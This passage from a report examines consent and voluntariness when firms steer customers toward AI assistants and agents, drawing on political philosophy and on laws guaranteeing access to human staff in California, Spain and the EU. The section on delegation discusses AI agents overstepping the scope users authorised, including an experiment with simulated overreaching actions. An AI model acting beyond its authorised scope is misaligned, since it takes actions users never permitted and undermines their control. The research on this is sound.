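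Colburn also argues that an alternative is unacceptable only if it would do the chooser serious harm, more than anyone could reasonably expect her to bear. This test applies to each alternative separately, so even a very generous discount for using a chatbot can't make the ordinary price unacceptable. Olsaretti accepts the point about beliefs, but she thinks the moral character of an option should count as well as the harm it does.

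### An adequate range of options

The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz considered autonomy over a whole life instead of in a single choice. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* lists Raz's three requirements for an autonomous life: the capacity for it, an adequate range of significant options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall recalls Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, but he isn't leading his life on his own terms because he can choose only among trivial things. For Raz, a range of options is adequate if it lets people use all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining and forming attachments. By that test, losing access to a bank teller matters little to most people.

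Wall thinks the test leaves out what people have already built their lives around. He describes a man who has built his life around family farming and loses his farm to market pressure. He may still have plenty of other options, but he has lost what Wall calls a vital option, one he needs to live the life he has chosen. A bank branch could be a vital option for an elderly woman who manages her own money there, can't use a smartphone, and will have to hand everything over to her son if it closes.

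### Authorising and going along

A person can choose something voluntarily without giving permission for anything. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp make this distinction in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book on informed consent, where they define consent as an autonomous authorisation. Their definition includes the usual medical ethics conditions of understanding and freedom from control, but signalling agreement is not enough. The person must intentionally authorise someone else to act, handing over her authority and accepting some responsibility for the result.

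In their example, John falls short of this when he agrees to a treatment because he sees the doctor as the person in charge. He submits to the plan, as a schoolchild submits to a head teacher's punishment, but he doesn't authorise it.

Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. They imagine Carol, a 19-year-old who gives a kidney to her twin sister after long and careful thought, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. The opposite happens when a hospital gets a signature from a patient who doesn't know what the form says. Health professionals sometimes call this "consenting the patient". A firm that collects a click on its new terms may be doing much the same.

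### Where the verdicts differ

Suppose a bank moves a customer to an AI assistant in one of four ways. Faden and Beauchamp wrote about medicine and research, so the last column extends their definition to a new setting.

| What the bank does | Nozick: is her use voluntary? | Olsaretti: is her use voluntary? | Raz: is she still autonomous? | Faden and Beauchamp: does her use authorise anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
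| Charges $3 to speak to a person | Yes | Yes, unless she would have to go without something like food to pay | Almost always | Only what she knowingly asks the assistant to do |
| Closes the human channel | Yes | No, if she uses the assistant only because she has no acceptable alternative | Depends on how much of her life relied on it | Perhaps not, because she may only be submitting |
| Hides the way to reach a person | No, if the concealment amounts to fraud | No, if she wrongly believes that her other options are unacceptable | Less so, if the bank is manipulating her | No, because she doesn't understand her options |
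| Switches the assistant on by default, and she never notices | Depends on what she agreed to earlier | The definition doesn't settle it | Depends on what is at stake | No |

The four accounts mostly agree about the fee. Nozick and Olsaretti disagree about closing the channel, because he looks at what the bank was entitled to do and she looks at what options the customer has left. Her answer also depends on the customer. Someone who was already happily using the app is like Wendy, so the closure doesn't make her use non-voluntary.

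The theories split in a less expected way when a firm hides an option. Microsoft's emails to Australian customers left out the cheaper plan without Copilot, so some subscribers may have thought they had to pay more or lose Word. Losing Word wouldn't seriously harm most people, so on Colburn's version of the theory they still renewed voluntarily. Olsaretti designed her test for hunger and dangerous work, and it misses a lot of ordinary commercial trickery. Nozick's test can be stricter here, because libertarians count fraud as a violation of rights. Faden and Beauchamp's account fits the problem most directly, because a person who doesn't know about the cheaper plan hasn't given informed permission for the higher price.

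Olsaretti's theory has trouble with a default that the customer never notices. It treats any action as voluntary unless the person does it for lack of an acceptable alternative. A customer who never noticed the change wasn't responding to their alternatives, so the theory counts their use as voluntary. Colburn partly repairs this by adding that people who don't know they have more than one option are unlikely to be able to act voluntarily. On Hume's account, and on Faden and Beauchamp's, the customer clearly hasn't consented, because nobody can give permission by failing to notice something.

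### Does a bank owe anyone a teller?

Firms have a good defence of most push policies, and it begins with ownership. Nozick imagines someone lending a bus to a group of people for a year. They come to depend on it, and when the owner returns, they claim a say in what happens to it because the decision will greatly affect their lives. Nozick thinks they have no such right, since they came to rely on the bus because having it made them better off. He also argues that an orchestra's musicians had no right to vote on whether their conductor, Arturo Toscanini, retired, even though their livelihoods depended on his decision. By the same reasoning, a supermarket that has employed cashiers for fifty years doesn't owe its customers a cashier next year.

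The comparison isn't exact. The bus owner told the borrowers when he would want it back, while banks rarely told customers that tellers were temporary. Customers also paid for the service, through fees or through the bank's use of their deposits. These differences support a duty to give plenty of notice, but not a duty to keep the branch open forever.

A firm can also argue that customers who dislike the change can go to a competitor, and that somebody has to pay to keep the old channel open. In an invented example, a branch costs $200,000 a year and the bank has 10,000 customers nearby, 400 of whom can't manage without it. If all the customers share the cost equally, each pays $20 a year, but if only the 400 pay, each pays $500. The other 9,600 may reasonably ask why they should subsidise a service they don't use.

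Wall distinguishes an interest from a claim. The 400 have an interest in the branch, but they have a claim to it only if that interest is weighty enough to justify imposing a duty on others. Twenty dollars a year seems a modest price for letting 400 people control their own money, but a high one for sparing them a few minutes with an app. Wall adds that a society deciding against such people should admit it is putting economic interests ahead of their autonomy.

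The argument from competition is weakest when all the rivals make the same change. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (Widerquist, 2008) summarises a common philosophical position that dealings between people are voluntary only if each has an exit option, meaning a reasonable alternative to taking part. In a town where every bank has closed its branch, a customer can switch banking apps but can't avoid them unless she gives up her bank account. She might then have trouble receiving wages or paying rent, so the lack of an exit option matters more for banking than for, say, photo editing.

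On Nozick's view, the last customer still chooses voluntarily if each bank was entitled to close its branch, because that customer is in Z's position. But when a firm says customers are free to leave, it suggests that those who stay have accepted its terms. That doesn't follow if they had no real way to leave. The firm can still say that it owed them nothing, but that isn't evidence that they agreed.

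Olsaretti also distinguishes between a firm that happens to be someone's only option and one that exploits that position. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein, 2022) quotes her discussion of a traveller lost in the desert. A guide who lets the traveller follow him out does nothing wrong, but one who agrees only if the traveller signs up for ten years of work at subsistence wages commits an injustice, because he sets the terms so that the traveller is forced to accept them. By analogy, the last bank in town may offer its app on ordinary terms, but it shouldn't use its position to demand the right to train AI on customers' conversations. Bornschein doubts that even the second guide forces anyone, since he didn't get the traveller lost.

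### When protecting choice does harm

A strict standard of voluntariness can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Bornschein considers a rule that would make a contract unenforceable if one party had entered it for lack of an acceptable alternative. Very poor people would then struggle to make any contract at all, because lenders, banks and employers couldn't rely on their promises and would have reason to turn them away. It is therefore safer to respond to a lack of alternatives by giving people better ones than by cancelling the agreements they have made.

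Strict standards of understanding have a similar drawback. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* objects that the autonomous authorisation account stops people from joining medical research they don't understand well enough, even if joining would probably fit their own preferences. Requiring people to show that they understand an AI assistant before using it would likewise keep out many who would have liked it.

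More options aren't always better. Wall notes that some options tempt people away from their own plans, so a person trying to save may be better off if her bank's app never offers her an instant loan. People also have an interest in being able to commit themselves, which means giving up later options. But a protective rule can override a person's preference, just as a firm can. Among the Filipino job applicants who made a choice, 78% chose an AI interview, which a ban would have denied them.

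### Liking what is left

Customers often come to like a change they first resisted. A firm may take this as proof that it was right to push them, but people also adjust their wishes to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people stop wanting something because they can't have it, without realising that this is the reason. His example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour.

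Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Suppose a customer complained when her branch closed but says five years later that she prefers the app. She may have learned that the app is quicker, or she may have adapted by no longer thinking about a branch that won't reopen. Elster's test is whether the preference would reverse if the old option returned. If she would go back to a reopened branch, she has adapted; otherwise, she has probably learned something. Firms can seldom apply this test because they seldom reopen branches.

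Not every adapted preference should be dismissed. David Enoch, a philosopher who writes on consent and autonomy, points out that people usually consent from a heavily restricted set of options, and that the force of their consent depends strongly on those conditions. But everyone's options are restricted, and nearly everyone learns to value some of what is available. If that alone made a preference suspect, other people could justify overriding almost any choice.

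The philosopher Serene Khader offers a narrower test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). It picks out preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions unfavourable to it, and that would probably change under better conditions. She also warns against assuming that people with such preferences can't think for themselves, since they may be making the best of bad options. Liking a banking app falls far short of meeting this test. It might apply to the preference of the elderly woman who used to run her own finances and now says she is happy to leave everything to her son.

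Even a preference that came from learning can't count as permission after the fact. If a doctor removes a mole without asking and the patient is later delighted, her delight is a good reason to forgive the doctor, but she still didn't permit the operation. Hume made this point about England's change of monarch in 1688. He didn't doubt that most of the nation's ten million people accepted the result willingly, but a majority of about seven hundred had decided it without leaving the choice to the rest. He also observed that subjects who first obey a conqueror out of fear come in time to regard his family as their lawful rulers.

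Users' later satisfaction matters when a firm didn't need their permission. If a bank was entitled to close a branch, for example, satisfied customers are some evidence that the closure did them little harm. If the firm did need permission, it can ask for it now. Informed consent from users who can easily refuse covers what the firm does from then on.

### Permission for acts not yet known

An AI agent can't pay bills or book travel unless the customer gives it some power over her affairs, which she doesn't have to do when she asks a chatbot a question. A firm that pushes customers onto agents is therefore pushing them to give this permission, which also covers acts that nobody has specified yet. *Artificial Id* (2026) calls this standing delegation, in which the user sets a scope and the agent chooses what to do within it as conditions change.

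Broad permission can be valid. Faden and Beauchamp say that people may authorise broadly, within general guidelines, or narrowly, for one specific procedure. They say a patient could authorise a doctor to make every decision about her treatment. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a user who sends an agent to a website is exercising her own autonomy, and that the agent is her chosen tool, like a browser. This argument holds only within the scope she authorised. It would be wrong for an agent to use her access to collect training data for the company behind its AI model.

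The scope of a user's consent to an agent's actions is hard to define. If a user asks for a cheap weekend in Lisbon, the agent may search several sites, create an account, share her passport number, pay a deposit and ask a hotel's own agent for a discount. She asked for none of these steps separately. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that one request can set off a cascade of actions across many services, and that another agent may keep acting on her consent after she has changed her mind. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which is about personal data, explains that the usual idea of consent fits poorly here because it assumes that people know specifically what they are permitting, can foresee the results, and can reverse them.

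*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that permission should be explicit, limited to a particular task and easy to withdraw. Users should be able to see a log of what the agent did, and the agent should ask again before high-risk acts such as irreversible transfers, changes to security settings and legally binding submissions.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) puts a similar idea into mathematics. It notes that institutions already approve rules instead of every individual act, and defines a "delegation envelope", the set of acts an agent may carry out without asking. In simplified form, the agent may do *a* only if:

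Pr(*a* is authorised) ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*))

Here *R*(*a*) is how serious the act is, and *α* is a threshold that never falls as seriousness rises. With invented numbers, the threshold might be 90% for reordering milk and 99.5% for moving savings. An agent that is 95% sure of its authority in both cases reorders the milk and asks before moving the savings.

The formula implies that an agent with standing permission will sometimes overstep it. If the agent carries out 200 acts a year and is 99% sure that it may do each one, it will overstep about twice a year even if its estimates are accurate. A user who approves a broad scope accepts some of these errors in advance, and she should know that before she agrees.

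People may delegate without thinking about the scope of what they permit. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Cantucci and others of 373 people, in which a robot's competence was the main reason people trusted it with tasks. People may therefore hand over more as agents improve, without deciding to permit more. The paper also discusses whether a user has consented when a machine works out her goals and acts on them unasked. Faden and Beauchamp's definition implies that she hasn't, even if the machine is right about her goals, because authorising is something a person does intentionally.

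Asking users to set rules in advance did badly in an experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately, others had an AI model review the actions for them, and a third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

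The people who set rules blocked a smaller share of the overreach than those who had to approve or block each action, by about 20 percentage points, and a smaller share than the AI reviewer, by about 15 points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Yan's design can't show why they approved more than the people who had set no rules. Some may have found the extra actions useful, and none of them had real money or messages at stake. Still, a firm that could show a user's approval for each of those 133 actions would have proof of consent in the institutional sense, but much weaker evidence that the user had understood what she was permitting.

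*Artificial Id* adds that a user hasn't necessarily authorised a particular act just because an agent has her password or card. It proposes a record that links each act to the agent that chose it and to the part of the user's permission that covered it. Such a record can't show consent from people who gave no permission, such as a friend whose address the agent passes to a shop.

Pressure makes these problems worse, because a person who needs a service has little room to negotiate how much authority she gives it. If a bank made its agent the only way to pay a bill, and the agent required general authority over the account, a customer would have to let it move her savings to pay for electricity. Under the rules in *Delegation Rights*, that permission would be invalid even if she gave it willingly, because agreeing to one task must not become a general licence to act in her account. The bank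 could solve most of the problem by letting her authorise only the electricity payment.

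## What do laws require firms to keep open?

A bank that makes its AI agent the only way to pay a bill may not get valid consent to the agent's wider powers, but in most places it can still close the other ways to pay. Legislators have mostly let firms do this and passed narrower rules, usually in response to one kind of pressure at a time.

### California's right to reach a person

On 28 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1609, which deals with obstruction. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Faisal (2026), in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*. The final text, reproduced on CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally and customers whose account address is in California. It covers goods and paid services, so people who use the free version of an app get no rights from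 it. Covered businesses have these duties:

- Disclosure: they may not pass a chatbot off as human, and must identify it if a reasonable person would probably be misled.
- A way to ask: during regular business hours, customers must be able to request an employee on every customer service channel, through ordinary commands, menu choices or speech.
- A time limit: the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day.
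- Limits on holding: after the first connection, it must make a good-faith effort to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and the total to one hour.

The time limits are flexible. A business acts in good faith if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so a 40-minute wait isn't necessarily a violation. Only public prosecutors can sue, for up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. Hospitals and credit reporting agencies are exempt, as are phone and water companies that comply with the state's existing service rules. Emergencies and computer outages also excuse a business.

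The Act appears to let a business either connect a customer to a person or offer an appointment, so someone who loses access to an account on a Friday afternoon may have to wait until Monday. It doesn't require firms without a phone line to open one, and no provision clearly stops a firm from closing one later. It also doesn't ban charging a fee to speak to a person or specify what that person must be able to do. A company could comply by connecting callers to agents who can't give refunds, like those in the Indian call centre that Dukes and Zhu studied.

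### From five minutes to fifteen

The bill gave businesses five minutes to connect a customer to an agent when the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced it in January. In the letter *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and ten other associations objected strongly, warning that rushed agents would make mistakes. Their best example was a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to move a pension. Checking that claim takes time, and a rushed agent might let a fraudster through.

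The letter also argued that a duty to offer phone support would force each business to run dozens of call centres with hundreds or thousands of staff. This claim needs some caution because the letter gave no dollar estimate and the associations' members would have to pay for the staff. Legislators dropped the phone requirement anyway, along with the duty to serve users of free products.

Lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour, Zbur told GovTech, a news outlet covering government technology, before he agreed to a compromise. The extra ten minutes matter a good deal to an employer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 people ask for an employee during a one-hour peak and each conversation takes ten minutes. An agent can handle six an hour, so *n* agents handle 6*n*, and the last caller of the hour waits:

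(600 − 6*n*) ÷ 6*n* hours

With 80 agents, the wait is 120 ÷ 480 of an hour, or 15 minutes. Keeping it below five minutes takes 93 agents. A 15-minute limit cuts peak staffing by about 14% compared with a five-minute limit, and a firm that books appointments for the following day can cut it further. Real calls arrive less evenly, so a real call centre would need more agents in both cases.

A 15-minute wait is also long enough to send many people back to the chatbot. In a survey of 594 consumers quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone asked, would wait 11 minutes or more.

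In its testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), the libertarian Reason Foundation objected that the bill didn't require businesses to record response times, so the attorney general would have to prove violations from customers' complaints alone. The final Act doesn't require such records either. Legislators also removed an earlier requirement that businesses run a complaints process for people who couldn't reach an agent, but prosecutors no longer have to show a "pattern or practice" of violations.

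The Act doesn't specify whether each neglected request counts as a separate violation. If courts decide that it does, one $10,000 penalty would cancel the forecast saving of $0.70 each on about 14,000 chatbot conversations. Such penalties would deter firms only if prosecutors brought cases and could prove them.

The Foundation wanted a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or a machine. This would suit a future in which AI agents do better than employees, and it would stop a firm from complying just by quickly connecting customers to someone who can't help. But somebody has to decide what counts as solved, and a firm might include customers who gave up. The standard would need independent checks, which AB 1609 lacks.

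Unions also had an interest in the law. The Communications Workers of America, which represents call-centre staff, sponsored the bill, and other unions supported it. A law that preserves call-centre jobs may still help customers, but a union has reason to want more calls answered by people even when a chatbot would answer them well.

California's AB 578 is a related law for food delivery. According to Contact Center Pipeline, a trade magazine, delivery companies may use automation but can't make it the only option in a live dispute over money or service.

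A bill in Congress would go further than AB 1609 in one respect, by letting callers demand an employee in the United States. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in July 2025. According to Congress.wiki's summary, the bill would require companies to disclose their use of AI and to transfer callers immediately if they ask. It would also make companies that move call centres abroad ineligible for federal grants. Gallego wanted to protect about three million American call-centre workers, according to CBS News (2025). The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

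### Three minutes in Spain

Spain's customer service law is stricter. It covers suppliers of water, gas, electricity, passenger transport and post, whatever their size. It also covers other companies that sell to consumers if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The law, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2025), bans answering machines and similar systems as the only form of customer service. Customers must be able to ask for a person from the main menu and at any point in a conversation with a bot.

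Firms must attend to 95% of these requests in under three minutes "on average", which awkwardly combines a percentage with an average. If half of those customers waited 30 seconds and half waited five minutes, the average would be two minutes and 45 seconds, and the firm could presumably claim to comply. Firms also must not hang up on people because the wait has become too long, and dissatisfied callers can ask for a supervisor.

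Spain's law addresses the Reason Foundation's objection about proof. Firms must show that they comply, and accredited auditors must check their service measurements every year. The law also limits price steering by requiring customer service to be free and barring firms from earning extra income from it at customers' expense.

It even protects some older channels. Customers must be able to make enquiries and complaints through whichever channel they used to start the contract, and also by post, by phone and electronically. Someone who signed up at a counter can therefore still complain there, but may not be able to do everything else there. Banks and phone companies mainly follow their own industries' rules, so this doesn't generally guarantee access to a bank branch.

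Spain's law came into force on 28 December 2025. KPMG (2026) reports that firms have 12 months to adapt, though the law's preamble gives six. In October 2026, *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026) still described the December deadline as upcoming. There is therefore no record yet of how well firms comply in Spain, and there is none in California. Easier access to staff may not always cost firms more, since the help desk that Kagan and colleagues simulated saved money by offering it.

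### The European Union's narrower right

EU customers have a right to human help when they buy financial services at a distance, such as a loan or an insurance policy online. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a contract, the customer can insist on human intervention before signing. This right comes from Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* (2023). The text published by the Council of the EU (2023) adds that human intervention should be free and available during the company's business hours.

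After signing, the customer has the right only "in justified cases", such as renewing a contract or running into major difficulties. The directive therefore does most for people deciding whether to buy, whereas the people in the CFPB's complaint files were mostly trying to fix something that had already gone wrong.

EU member states had until 19 December 2025 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026) reported that Ireland's finance department was still implementing the new rules in July 2026. Wilson wrote that "shoppers" would get the right, but it doesn't cover a dispute with a clothes shop. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) explains that EU consumers have no right to talk to a human that applies across all industries, a gap the European Commission noted in its review of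 consumer law.

### Laws on price and on keeping the old channel

Far fewer laws deal with fees and closures. Oregon's petrol law is one of the clearest examples. The state banned self-service in 1951, later relaxed the ban in rural areas, and in August 2023 let drivers across the state fill their own tanks. In the more populated counties, stations may make no more than half of their pumps self-service. They must provide attendants for the rest and charge the same price for both kinds of service.

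Oregon therefore rules out the discount that moved most American drivers to self-service. Drivers pay the same price whether or not they use an attendant, so those who serve themselves gain nothing except perhaps a shorter wait. All drivers presumably pay for the attendants through the price of petrol. Because the two kinds of pump stand side by side at the same price, drivers' choices are unusually good evidence of what they prefer.

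Long Beach, California, passed an ordinance in 2025 that regulates self-checkout in large food shops and pharmacies. Stores must assign one employee to every three self-checkout machines, keep at least one ordinary till staffed and limit self-checkout to 15 items. Supporters were mainly concerned about theft and worker safety, but the staffed-till rule also protects shoppers who want a cashier.

Some supermarkets responded by closing their self-checkouts and putting up signs that blamed the ordinance, although it only required them to supervise the machines. Shoppers who preferred self-checkout lost that choice, at least for a time. A store can always comply with a staffing rule for an automated channel by removing the channel, and it may have political reasons to do so where customers can see.

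Laws protect cash more often than any other channel. Since 2020 New York City has required most shops and restaurants to accept cash and barred them from charging cash customers more. A shop can refuse cash if it has a machine that loads banknotes onto a prepaid card without a fee. In October 2024 Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay in cash in shops. The right doesn't cover unstaffed premises, so it applies to fewer shops as more of them operate without staff.

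Britain also protects access to cash. Under Financial Conduct Authority rules introduced in September 2024, the largest banks must assess the effect on local people before they close a branch or cash machine, and must fill significant gaps in access to cash. A shared banking hub or a machine may be enough. The rules cover withdrawing and depositing cash, so they don't help much if a customer needs a person to explain a suspicious payment.

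These laws require different things of firms, but price matters in all of them. If New York let shops add $5 to every cash purchase, a cash-only shopper would keep her right to pay in cash but lose most of its value.

### Consent and automated decisions

European data protection law comes closest to a general rule on pressure, but it covers only personal data. Under Article 7(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), courts and regulators deciding whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether a firm made a service conditional on data use that the service doesn't need. An electricity company that refused to sell electricity unless customers let it train AI on their phone calls would struggle to show that they had consented freely.

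The EU's Court of Justice applied this reasoning to Meta in July 2023. It decided that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance counts as evidence against free choice. Users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole service. Meta might have to offer an equivalent version without that data use, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The EU's courts therefore let firms use price to steer users to some extent, and the dispute is now about how large the fee may be.

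Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Firms may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog on data regulation, summarises this as a right to human review.

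In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on it, so firms can't avoid the article by splitting a decision between two companies. Most customer service falls outside the article, because a chatbot that gives a confusing answer about a refund policy hasn't made a decision in this sense. The article also wouldn't cover an AI job interview like those in the Philippines if a recruiter really reviewed each one and chose whom to hire.

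In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 that would let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would settle the argument over that point in favour of firms. Applicants would keep the right to have a person review the decision afterwards.

### Screens and defaults

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing their screens in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that seriously impair free and informed choices. It applies to services that publish what their users post, such as social networks and marketplaces, but not to a bank's own app or a word processor. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's law on unfair commercial practices already covers, and these include many ordinary deceptive patterns.

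The Commission has still used it. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including the design of its blue checkmark. Users could buy the mark without a meaningful identity check, although people had long taken it to mean an account was verified.

The 2023 directive on financial services has a similar ban for firms that sell to consumers at a distance. But member states only have to act against one of three practices: making some choices more prominent, asking again after the customer has chosen, and making it harder to leave than to join. A country could therefore deal with hard cancellations and set no specific rule on repeated AI pop-ups.

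The Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. Its review of consumer law, published in October 2024, estimated that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, while complying with EU consumer law cost businesses at most €737 million. The comparison supports stronger rules but gives little indication of what any particular new rule would cost. LexisNexis noted in June 2025 that it was uncertain whether the Commission would propose a right to deal with a person.

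American law regulates design less broadly and relies here mainly on a subscription law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The act requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a recurring charge clearly, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon under the act in 2023 over Prime, the company's paid membership.

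The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. Cancelling took four pages, six clicks and a choice among fifteen options, and employees called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. In September 2025 Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to about 35 million customers, to show a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easy.

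As in other disputes about use and consent, the parties to the Amazon settlement had to infer what people had meant to do, because nobody could ask all 35 million of them. They treated very low use as a sign that a customer hadn't wanted the membership. Amazon automatically refunded people who had joined through the disputed screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period, up to $51 each. Relying on low use is a sensible shortcut, but heavy use doesn't prove that a customer wanted the membership. Someone enrolled by accident might use the free delivery because she was already paying for it.

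In July 2025, two months before the settlement, a federal appeals court struck down a broader FTC rule that would have made cancelling as easy as signing up. It did so because the agency had skipped a required step in making the rule. California has a narrower law, AB 656, which has required social media platforms since January 2026 to offer a clear way to delete an account. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the law also bars platforms from using deceptive patterns to make deletion harder.

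The consumer cases against Microsoft in Australia and Britain also turn on what customers knew.

### What each law secures

The table compares the main rules. A "route out" means a way to leave the automated channel or the contract.

| Rule | Information | Route out | Equal price | Survival of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Chatbots may not pose as people | A person in 15 minutes or an appointment, in good faith | No rule | Some human service, but not a phone line |
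| Spain, customer service law | Contact channels and service levels | A person on request | Service must be free | Post, phone, electronic and original channel for enquiries and complaints |
| EU, distance financial services | Explanation of the contract | A person before signing, sometimes after | Human help is free | No rule beyond that |
| Oregon, petrol | No rule | Attendants at other pumps | Yes | At least half the pumps in populated counties |
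| Long Beach, self-checkout | No rule | A staffed till | No rule | At least one staffed till |
| New York City, cash | No rule | Paying in cash | Yes | Yes, unless a machine converts the cash |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Firms must disclose such decisions | Human review, in most cases | No rule | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No deceptive design | No obstructive design | No rule | No |
| US subscription law | Clear terms before payment | Simple cancellation | No rule | No |

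The easiest thing to require of firms is that they inform users, but information mainly helps people who can act on it. A customer who learns that she is talking to a chatbot but can't reach anyone else has gained very little. A way to reach a person helps her more, though it depends on enough employees being available. The few laws that require firms to keep an alternative cover specific objects, such as petrol pumps, tills or banknotes. No rule in the table stops a firm from removing the non-AI version of its software.

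### A right not to use the internet

Some legal scholars want to replace this patchwork with a general right. Dariusz Kloza asked in *The Right Not to Use the Internet* (2024) whether human rights law protects people who would rather do things offline. The question has become pressing because people increasingly need the internet to pay taxes, claim benefits, see a doctor or hold a bank account.

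One argument for a right to stay offline is that many freedoms also cover refusal. Freedom of religion includes the freedom to have no religion. In 1981 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated the rights of three railway workers who lost their jobs for refusing to join a union. If people have a right to go online, they may also have a right not to. Another argument is based on what people lose when offline options close. A pensioner who can't file a tax return on paper needs a device, a connection and certain skills before she can obey the law.

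In June 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved adding a right to "digital integrity" to the canton's constitution. This includes a right to an offline life. The provision mainly concerns the canton's own authorities, so it gives people no clear claim against a supermarket or bank.

The case for a right to offline service is weakest for private firms, because a shopper can usually find another shop but a taxpayer can't choose another tax office. Offline services are also expensive to run, since they need staff and premises even when few people use them. Officials might also offer a paper form instead of making the website usable, leaving disabled and older people with a slower, second-class service. A narrower right would meet most of these objections. It could cover public services and essential private ones, such as banking and electricity, but not services like photo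 editing.

### A right to refuse AI

A right to refuse AI is different from a right to offline service, because a person may be happy to use the internet but want a human to make a particular decision. In *The Right to Refuse Diagnostics and Treatment Planning by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis because doctors help patients form and act on their own values, AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, and patients may reasonably worry about what AI will do to healthcare and society.

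Their last reason is unusual because it doesn't depend on the AI being worse. A patient could accept that a system diagnoses more accurately and still refuse to help make its use normal, out of what Sen called commitment.

Iñigo de Miguel Beriain, in a reply the same year, agreed that patients should have the right but based it on autonomy and social pluralism. He objected that a test of rational concern would force hospitals to judge patients' beliefs. He also argued that a doctor shouldn't have to cause unnecessary harm by working without AI, and that the right should give way if it costs too much or deprives other patients of adequate care. These limits matter more as AI improves. If a scan takes a radiologist half an hour and a machine a few seconds, each refusal lengthens the queue for everyone.

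In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejected the idea that people should have such a right. He argued that human decisions are also biased and opaque, and that people can often test and correct a machine more easily than a judge or an official. He thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. This resembles the Reason Foundation's proposal to ask whether the customer got help instead of who provided it.

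Huq's argument is strong where the only aim is a correct decision. It is weaker where people want someone who can make an exception, or need to explain a problem the designers didn't foresee, as many of the customers who complained to the CFPB did. A system can be well calibrated over a million customers and still give one of them no way to explain her problem.

A right to human review also gives little protection when the reviewer adds nothing. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The reviewer may lack the time, information or authority to overrule the machine, and a firm can then cite the review as proof of fairness. A law that requires access to a person within 15 minutes has the same weakness unless that person can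 reconsider the case and change the result.

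## What does the history of self-service predict about AI agents?

People now meet AI agents in two ways. A firm can have customers with a problem deal with its agent before they reach staff, as the Nordic bank Lunar does, or a person can use their own agent to deal with firms. Cash machines, phone menus and chatbots all belonged to firms, so their history is a better guide to firms' agents than to personal ones.

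### The personal agents of 2026

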